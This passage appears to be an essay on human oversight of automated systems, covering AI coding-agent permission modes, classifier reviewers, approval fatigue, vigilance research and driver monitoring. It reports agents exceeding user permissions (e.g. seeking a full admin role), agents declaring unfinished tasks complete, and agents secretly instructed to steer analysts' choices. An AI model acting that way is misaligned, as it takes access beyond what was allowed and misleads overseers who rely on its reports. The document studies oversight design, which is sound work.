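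Records of interventions have a similar drawback. They help a household notice that it uses the heating's party button several times a week and should change the schedule, but Herrmann and colleagues point out that they can be more sensitive than ordinary usage data. If somebody regularly deletes a voice assistant's recordings from Thursday evenings, the log of deletions shows when they had something to hide. Herrmann and colleagues suggest keeping the data that a service needs separate from the data used to improve its configuration.

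Employees who are able to intervene may still be afraid to, and a clear interface will do little to help if they expect to be blamed by their organisation when a pump fails. Herrmann argues that workers will reject an AI system's maintenance request only if their managers protect or encourage such decisions. Managers also have to decide who may intervene and under what conditions.

### How programmers supervise an AI agent

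As people gain experience with AI agents, they seem to move toward supervising them by intervening. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action. Users can instead approve everything automatically and interrupt the agent if they want to redirect it.

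| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds. Anthropic concludes that people shift from approving individual actions to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. New users rarely have to interrupt because they can refuse an action when the agent asks. Experienced users let the agent act without asking in more of their sessions, so they need another way to correct it. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the rise in interruptions and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

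In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Some interruptions are therefore ordinary collaboration and are weak evidence of whether people catch errors.

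Anthropic offers other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. New users start with approval switched on, so some of the change may only reflect people discovering a setting. Programming is unusually easy to supervise because people can run and test code before release. The shift may be slower in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

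The study does not show whether users interrupted the right turns. Suppose 10 of every 100 turns contain a serious mistake, and a user interrupts nine of the 100. If she stops eight bad turns and one good one, she lets two mistakes through. If she stops three bad turns and six good ones, she lets seven through. Her interruption rate is 9% in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the uninterrupted turns to tell the cases apart.

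Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This fits Herrmann's view that interventions should be exceptional. But the agent was also improving over those months, so it is unclear whether the results came from better supervision or from a better agent that needed less of it.

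### Whether anybody notices in time

A faster control removes a larger share of the damage when people are already watching, because someone who has stopped watching cannot correct a problem until she learns of it. Suppose a garden sprinkler sticks open and does damage every minute it runs. If its owner is in the garden, she notices after one minute but takes five more to find the right setting in an app. A well-designed intervention button reduces those five minutes to one, so the sprinkler runs for two minutes instead of six. If she is at work and doesn't find out for an hour, the same button only reduces the total from 65 minutes to 61.

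Herrmann, Schmidt and Degeling acknowledge the problem and reply that designers have to provide timely alarms and other ways to attract attention, though the warning need not come from the machine. Other vehicles and people could alert the driver of an automated car, just as a neighbour could phone about the sprinkler. Relying on alarms brings back the difficulty of setting thresholds and avoiding false alarms, so designers who plan for intervention must still decide when to interrupt. Help from other people is more promising for unforeseen faults, but the neighbour has to know that the flooding is unintended and whom to call.

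The objection is weaker when an intervention begins with a person's own wish. The party host who wants the heating on late and the teenager who wants to sleep in both know this without monitoring the system. Many examples in the literature on intervention are of this kind, which makes noticing the need to intervene look easier than it would be with a leaking fuel tank.

When an action is easy to reverse, people have more time to notice a problem, because a late correction can still repair the damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is uncertain because the company used Claude to classify the actions and could not always see what happened afterwards. If it is roughly right, designers could require approval for the few actions nobody can undo and rely on later intervention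 for most of the rest.

Agents can also ask for an operator's attention. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it does so more often than people interrupt it. This helps when the agent recognises its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

If intervention works well, people may notice even less. Herrmann (2024), in *Evolution of interaction-free usage in the wake of AI*, predicts that people will mostly use computers without deliberate input. He expects better means of intervention to make more of this use possible, because people can correct unwanted effects when they occur. Each process may then be easier to correct, but someone running fifty of them is less likely to see which one needs correcting. Herrmann wants the processes to stay visible enough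 for users to check that they are working, which again depends partly on displays at the edge of attention.

Herrmann acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete intervention interface, only single features such as the party button, and that no empirical studies have derived the requirements for a full design. He thinks laboratory experiments would be difficult because interventions respond to exceptional problems that researchers cannot anticipate or systematically reproduce.

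That seems too pessimistic for parts of the proposal. Flight-simulator researchers have staged unexpected events for years, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway. A similar study could give some truck drivers an ordinary off switch for emergency braking and others a switch that turns the braking back on after a set time, then ask them an hour later whether it was on. The study would show how many drivers had lost emergency braking without knowing it, and whether its automatic return surprised those with the timed switch.

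## The case for letting software do the routine checking

A person running fifty automated processes can't follow every action, even if each one is easy to correct. The fifth answer to the feedback dilemma is to have software check each action before it happens, let routine ones through, and call a person only when it can't resolve the matter. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, treats human attention as a limited budget and compares a check that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred. The first reviewer can read every request carefully, but the second will have approved hundreds of harmless requests by the time a harmful one arrives, and will probably approve that too.

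Much of the recent evidence comes from AI coding agents, which take many small actions, including a few that can delete data or expose secrets. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, from August, a second AI model would replace the user as the default reviewer of actions in new sessions on most plans. Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor.

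### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of approving requests without reading them because there are so many. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission requests. A careful reviewer would also approve 97% if that many were harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

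Independent surveys also suggest that many people don't read the requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

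Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is too close to count as a difference. Knowing the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more problems and also face more requests, but the association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Telling people to be more careful therefore seems unlikely to help much.

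### What reaches the person

In auto mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project folder without review, since reading changes nothing and the user can inspect the edits later. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a separate model that compares each action with what the user asked for. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

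At Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier detected the mismatch and blocked the action. Such a block barely disrupts the user, because the agent can usually try something else without interrupting her. By the threshold rule for alarms, much weaker evidence can therefore justify a block than an interruption.

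OpenAI built a similar reviewer for its own coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent needs no permission | 9,280 |
| Left the sandbox after the reviewer approved | 713 |
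| Denied, and the agent continued by a safer route | 4 |
| Denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the user would have received 720 requests instead of three. OpenAI has been more cautious than Anthropic about the default. In OpenAI's developer documentation, the user is the default reviewer and the automated reviewer is optional.

### The study of 1,053 testers

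To compare its classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command could not run, since only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic then tested the classifier on the same commands.

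The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic also counted the commands that only one of them caught, from which the rest of this table follows:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a tester had also reviewed every command, the tester and the classifier together would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught only about 5% of what the classifier missed, so human review added almost nothing as a second check in this study.

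People caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's detection rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and those who had already been through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some probably never read the prompts, and others may not have understood what the command would do.

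Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it run for longer, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were not working on their own code and would have lost nothing if a command had deleted it, so they probably checked less carefully than a developer protecting her own database would. Even so, the testers would have had to do more than six times as well to match the software.

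### Can people do better with fewer or clearer requests?

People have performed much better than 13.6% in independent experiments, though on different tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, gave 113 people from outside the software industry a simulated day with an AI assistant. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven on average.

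For another group, an automated check allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the person. Those ten included all seven excessive actions, but people blocked only 53.9% of the excessive ones. Being asked less often evidently didn't make them more careful, contrary to what Turan's comparison would suggest. Eighteen actions may be too few for fatigue to matter, though, and some people may have been happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked.

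The wording of a request seems to matter more. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of which violated the user's instructions. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55% of the violations. Adding the exact details of the action, the original instructions and a full history reduced this to 32.5%. Organising the same facts around the action's consequence reduced it to 24.2%, although the sample was too small to be confident about this last improvement. The volunteers saw far more violations than a real user would, which probably kept them alert, but this was true with every prompt. Uninformative prompts therefore cause some of what looks like human inattention.

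Informative prompts take longer to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the display organised around consequences. At 33 seconds each, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take more than six and a half hours, while the three that reached the user would take less than two minutes. A person has time to read informative prompts only if something else handles most of the requests.

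### What the software misses

Anthropic had published less favorable figures in March 2026, five months before its study of testers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

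These figures reflect a trade-off between false blocks and misses. The classifier has two stages, a fast filter that blocks readily and a slower review of what it flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of real harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the review cut false blocks to 0.4% but let more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. The company wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

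OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did too much, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. Checkers can still improve. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs each command in isolation and judges the command's observed effects instead of its text. On one benchmark, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with this checker, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems.

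Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The comparison doesn't give the rate of harm across all sessions, which would be the same for both modes if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

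Users also choose the mode to suit the work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's account of three customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, more harm will occur in manual sessions partly because the work is riskier.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. His reading seems right. There is a strong case that software reviews routine actions better than a bored person does, but it is still uncertain how much better it is than an attentive one.

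### Approving plans rather than steps

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that reviewing a plan is more likely to change the outcome than reviewing a permission request, if both take the same effort. The higher rate doesn't prove that people read plans carefully, because plans may contain more that they dislike.

Dividing the work this way also makes sense because the user knows better than any checker whether a plan fits what she wants. The main question about a shell command is what it will do to the computer, which software can check hundreds of times a day without tiring. The 203 developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues mostly intervened over problems that a good plan could expose, because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than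 they had requested (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command as a reason.

Approving a plan doesn't guarantee the agent will follow it, so software still has to check the steps. It also helps to let users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the agent may look for another way to do something the user never wanted done.

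People can also pay attention to a plan without judging it independently. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advice programme for farmers. The analysts made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly instructed each agent to argue for a randomly selected option in each choice. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected without influence. Those who had already stated the opposite preference switched in 60% of cases.

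Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But a user who reads a plan closely and then agrees with it may have been persuaded by the agent that wrote it, and a low rejection rate would not show this.

### Who checks the checker?

One objection is that the feedback dilemma also applies to the classifier. When it misses a harmful action, the session continues as if nothing were wrong, just as a warning panel stays dark when its sensor is broken. Somebody has to notice the failure, but watching a classifier that rarely fails is as tedious as watching any other reliable machine.

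The strongest argument for software checking is that one team can test a checker on behalf of everyone who uses it. Engineers could run 1,000 known dangerous commands through it every night. If the number of misses rose from 110 to 200, they would know by morning without relying on users to notice. Measuring human reviewers once took more than 1,000 paid testers. OpenAI also monitors how often users override its automated reviewer and which commands the reviewer often flags.

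Such tests cover only the dangers someone thought to include, so they leave Norman's problem of unanticipated faults unsolved. Users also have to trust the company that runs the tests, and few keep the records they would need to check for themselves. Only 20% of the 203 developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, object that no checker can recover information the user never gave. If a user asks an agent to "fix this bug", even a perfect model may not know how much she is willing to let it change. They also cite industry practice, noting that all 21 products they examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code leaves routine approvals to software by default, but the point about missing information still holds.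 It supports having agents ask when instructions are ambiguous, as 57% of the 203 developers wanted, but not about every command.

One weakness of the present design is that Claude Code returns to manual approval after the third consecutive block. The testers did manual approval badly, and by this point the session is going wrong and the user may not have looked at it for an hour. A short account of what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier kept blocking it would serve her better. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggests that this context would help her more than another bare request to run a command.

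### Losing practice

The other main objection, from Bainbridge, is that people who stop doing a job lose the skill to take it over. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 about their use of AI. According to HotNews.ro's *O companie evaluată la 350 de miliarde de dolari*, staff worried that the deeper skills they need to write and check code would decay. One said that when producing results is so easy and fast, it gets harder to take the time to learn something.

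Keeping the permission prompts would do little about this. Someone who approves 97% of requests, most of them without much thought, gets little practice from doing so. The skill comes from writing and debugging code, and people do less of that because the agent does it, whoever approves the commands. Automated checking probably adds to the loss indirectly, since it lets agents work alone for longer. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

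The skill is still necessary, because a permission check screens for harmful actions and can pass work that is safe but wrong. Of the 203 developers, 41% often found that an agent had declared a task complete when parts were missing or broken, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. Agents also still need people's attention after the prompts are removed. Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, yet Inc. Russia reports that agents there spend 80% of session time waiting for a person to respond.

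Teams can use some of the time they save to keep people in practice. The Gusto engineer who checks each action on production infrastructure by hand gets practice on the work where a mistake would do the most harm. A team could also have its members regularly diagnose a failed task without an agent, as pilots rehearse engine failures in a simulator.

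## Can people keep watching a system that rarely fails?

A team that hands routine checks to software still needs someone to notice when the software is wrong. Continual reporting can work if people can watch a reliable system for hours, or if designers can restore their attention when it fades. Otherwise, people will stop following the reports, and designers will have to rely on alarms, on controls that suit someone who has not been watching, or on more software.

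### Mackworth's clock

People watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as a long watch goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the Second World War, trained and motivated observers in British airborne radar crews missed more of the blips that marked German submarines the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to find how long a shift should be, and published his best-known results in 1948.

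Mackworth's participants watched a 6-inch pointer move around a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which they had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

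People missed more skips after the first half hour and kept missing them. A break fully restored their performance. Some participants also had to wait for a telephone message, and they did worse overall until it arrived an hour into the task. The message encouraged them to try harder, and they then improved sharply. Others had a second display showing an aircraft approaching a danger zone and were warned to expect more signals there, but this made no difference.

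*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on military crews, reports that detection falls by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares detection curves from three laboratories. The best starts near 85% and ends near 75%, while the other two start around 70% and end just above 50%. People still caught at least half the signals late in the watch, but those signals came about every two minutes, whereas someone supervising a reliable machine may wait months for one.

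### Bainbridge's impossible task

Bainbridge concluded from this work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She therefore called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". The clock experiments don't quite support a claim that strong, because performance fell without collapsing. But the operators she described were waiting for much rarer events than Mackworth's participants, so she may still have been right about them.

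Bainbridge assigned the monitoring to automatic alarms with sound, then asked who would notice when the alarms stopped working. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Her other argument applies even to a perfectly alert operator. Plant managers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check it. If a computer weighs more variables than a person can, and faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and even that is difficult if the managers automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough.

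### Why steady reliability breeds complacency

Most operators have other work to do while they monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some, and the participants were supposed to catch those.

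For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, its reliability alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at noticing its failures. In a second condition, where monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

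A plausible explanation is that people form an opinion of the machine and then direct their attention where it seems more useful. A routine that behaves the same way for 20 minutes gives them no reason to reconsider, unlike one that keeps changing. Some of the constant routines performed poorly throughout, so it seems people can become complacent even about a mediocre machine if its performance doesn't change.

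Designers can't reasonably make a machine erratic to keep its operator alert. Giving the operator nothing else to do, as in the second condition, would defeat the main purpose of automation, which is to free people for other work. The sessions also lasted only half an hour, so they don't show whether operators would monitor as well through a night shift.

Complacency means checking a system less than its actual reliability warrants, so an operator who rarely looks at a machine is not necessarily complacent. Suppose a machine fails once in 10,000 hours, and an unnoticed failure wastes 100 hours of work. An hour of perfect watching then saves an average of 36 seconds of work (100/10,000 of an hour). Glancing at the machine for half a minute every hour is a sensible use of the operator's time, but most of the time spent watching it all night would be wasted. A driver has reason to watch more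 closely, because a failure could kill someone and the system may fail much more often.

### Does the laboratory create the decline?

The psychologist Peter Hancock thinks researchers have misread these experiments. His *In search of vigilance* (2013) calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for an illness that treatment causes. He argues that people sensibly give a bad display less attention when an experimenter forces them to watch it for no purpose of their own, and that they have not run out of the capacity to attend. He holds the designers of such displays and jobs responsible, and wants modern work to stop requiring this kind of monitoring.

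Some older experiments fit his view. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes work in which Adams and his associates had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. Their performance showed little or no decline, although they still missed signals. Other researchers found that more complex tasks made the decline worse, so variety alone does not solve the problem.

An operator supervising a reliable autopilot is in much the same position as Hancock's experimental subjects. Someone else imposed the task, the display hardly changes, and her efforts almost never achieve anything. Even if Hancock is right, we should still expect her to stop watching, although his argument changes who is to blame.

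### Evidence from real workplaces

Participants in an experiment also know that nobody will die if they miss a signal. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) counted only four earlier studies that had looked for the decrement in real work. The table lists those four and their own.

| Work | People studied | What happened over time |
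|---|---|---|
| Wartime airborne radar | Not reported | Detection fell after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 for aircraft |
| Air traffic radar, with simulated data mixed into live traffic | 16 operators | No decline |
| Airport baggage X-rays, with planted threats | Screeners working 20 minutes or up to 60 | No difference in the share of threats detected |
| Breast screening in Norway | 148 radiologists | Over 100 cases, correct detections fell 5% and false alarms 19% |
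| Breast screening in England | 360 experts | No significant change in detection, and fewer false alarms |

The English study is by far the strongest evidence against a universal half-hour limit. It covers mammograms from more than a million women, which experts examined during their normal work. The researchers tracked performance over as many as 200 women in a row without a break of at least 20 minutes. Most experts took more than two hours to examine that many. The share of women whom experts recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% at the start to 3.24% by the 200th woman. Experts also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55.

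"No significant change" could still include a small decline, though. The study estimates that the odds of detecting a cancer fell by 0.2% with every five additional women. That compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 women, which is close to the Norwegian result, and about 8% over 200. The uncertainty range for the 200-women figure runs from a 21% fall to a 3% rise, so any decline was modest and there may have been none.

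Fewer false alarms could mean that the experts became better at recognising cancer or that they began to demand more evidence before recalling anyone. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. If H is the share of real signals a person reports and F is the share of non-signals she reports by mistake, then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an operator starts by catching 85% of faults with false alarms on 5% of healthy readings, and later catches 75% with false alarms on 2.2%. Her sensitivity is about 2.7 both times, so she can tell faults from healthy readings as well as before. Her criterion has risen from 0.30 to 0.67, which means she wants more evidence before she speaks up.

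Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think a rising criterion explains their results and the Norwegian ones. Researchers have debated since 1963 whether it explains the decrement generally, and Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) argue that it does in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. *The vigilance decrement* adds a third possibility, that people stop attending to the display because they look away or daydream. The remedy depends on the cause, since an operator who has become reluctant to report may need reminding that faults happen, while one who has looked away needs something to draw her eyes back to the display.

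Reading mammograms also differs greatly from supervising an autopilot. The expert has to reach a decision about every woman, but the image stays on the screen until she does, and she chooses when to rest. Screening found cancer in about one woman in 122, often enough for the expert to remember what she is looking for. The autopilot's supervisor makes no regular decisions and may miss a signal that lasts only seconds. However, having to decide is not enough to keep people careful. The 1,053 testers of a coding agent decided on every request and approved most of the dangerous commands.

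Pace seems to matter as well. In the baggage study, where screeners controlled the timing, performance showed little sign of decline at low and medium workloads but did decline at high workloads. Cabrall (2016) found little overlap between the classic decrement and the tasks in published experiments on drivers' vigilance. Mackworth's half hour is therefore a poor basis for a rule about how long someone can supervise a car.

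### Giving people a turn at the controls

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that was not feasible. She knew of one automated plant where the operators switched to manual on the night shift unless managers were present, which may have helped them keep their skills.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues discuss a more systematic version, called adaptive automation, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*. It was meant to preserve the benefits of automation while limiting its drawbacks. The system sometimes shifts work back to the operator. A turn at the controls should help by breaking up the monitoring, refreshing her knowledge of what the process is doing and giving her practice.

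There is good evidence for interrupting the watch. Performance recovered fully after Mackworth's half-hour break, and *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. But breaks can also have drawbacks. The English mammogram readers recalled more healthy women just after a break, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues calculate that keeping the initial recall rate throughout would mean 28,400 additional recalls a year in a programme that screens two million women. They recommend letting experts choose their own breaks.

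Some cars have a milder version, in which the driver can steer without switching the automation off. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American road-safety organisation, found that drivers used to such systems were more willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose systems shut off when they tried to steer. This supports Abbink's case for shared control, although a driver who is willing to steer may still not notice when it is necessary.

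### Planting test events

Airports routinely insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays of real baggage. A screener who might never see a real bomb then sees simulated threats regularly, and learns whether she caught them. If she misses threats because her criterion for reporting them has risen, this should help, because people report more targets when they expect more. In an experiment Baddeley and Colquhoun published in 1969, targets appeared in 2% to 36% of the displays. When targets were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also gave more false alarms. *Vigilance and Target Detection* adds that people who trained with frequent signals did better in later tests, even when signals became rare.

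Planted events also let managers measure an operator's detection rate when real faults are too rare to reveal it. If two real faults occur in a year and the operator misses one, her true detection rate could be almost anything. But if her managers plant 100 realistic faults and she misses 40, they have enough data to know there is a problem.

Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A fake knife in a suitcase can test baggage screeners without making the X-ray machine look unreliable, but a fake autopilot failure would make pilots doubt the autopilot and could be dangerous in flight. A designer can reduce the harm by faking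 the failure in the display and telling the operator immediately afterwards that it was a test.

The evidence that planted images make screeners good at their job is weak. The baggage study used planted images in both groups, so it couldn't test their effect. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention an undercover operation in which airport screeners missed more than 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives, even though planting images is standard practice. Screeners may be good at finding the images in the software's library but worse at finding what an inspector has hidden in a real bag. An operator who trains on planted faults could likewise be worse at finding faults that nobody thought to plant.

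### Teaching drivers to satisfy the monitor

Millions of people now supervise partial automation in cars. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. Designers know that drivers' minds wander, so most of these cars monitor drivers and remind them to pay attention.

In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people for a month as they learned to use Tesla's Autopilot in a 2020 Model 3. The car inferred attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light, then added sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

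| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated warnings per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |

Drivers learned how long they could do something else before the car issued a reminder, and they learned to respond before the warnings escalated. In the periods around the initial reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road in week 4 than in week 1, and the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points. They also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder ended.

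The reminders had other faults. About half of them came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor. Some drivers responded by moving the wheel with a knee. The first reminder was meant to restore attention to the road, but it was purely visual and drew drivers' eyes to a screen. They looked at the road only 56% of the time while it was showing, compared with 77% just before. Across the study there was one alert for every 3 miles of automated driving.

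Severe consequences changed behaviour. Drivers were locked out 16 times, but only once in the fourth week. One person accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so this is weak evidence about drivers in general. Mueller and colleagues also examined only the seconds around each alert, so their results don't show how attentive people were during the rest of the trip.

Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, a study in which 29 people in three groups drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to be handling a phone or food, or to have both hands off the wheel, when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove manually. The third group had updated attention reminders but was still distracted more than 30% of the time, according to IIHS's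 *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). That group was also made up of frequent highway drivers, so the comparison can't establish whether the new reminders helped.

A camera that follows the driver's eyes measures something closer to attention than a steering sensor does, and it is harder to fool by resting a knee on the wheel, but it can still fail. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concerns two crashes in Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and monitors them with a camera. One Mustang hit a stationary car at highway speed in San Antonio on February 24, 2024, and another did the same in Philadelphia eight days later. CNN (2026) reports that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or steered away, and that the driver monitoring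 did not detect glances away from the road.

The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes, and called for monitoring that detects distraction better. One of the drivers was also intoxicated and using a phone, problems that reminders are unlikely to fix. The crashes show the consequences of a lenient setting, though two cases can't establish how often eye monitoring fails. At 70 miles an hour, a monitor that allows a five-second glance away from the road lets the car travel about 150 metres while the driver isn't watching.

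Stricter monitoring could close that gap, but a driver can look straight ahead while thinking about something else. Mackworth's participants had little to look at except the clock, and they still missed the skips. Reminders can therefore keep a driver's eyes on the road, which helps when a hazard is conspicuous, but they don't ensure that she will notice a subtle one. IIHS president David Harkey told WTOP News, in *New driver-assist, self-driving tech promising, but complete safety data still years out* (2026), that partial automation can improve safety, but that researchers worry it will encourage risky behaviour and distraction.

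### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much to expect of a person who watches a machine. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help to run critical infrastructure. Companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

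- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

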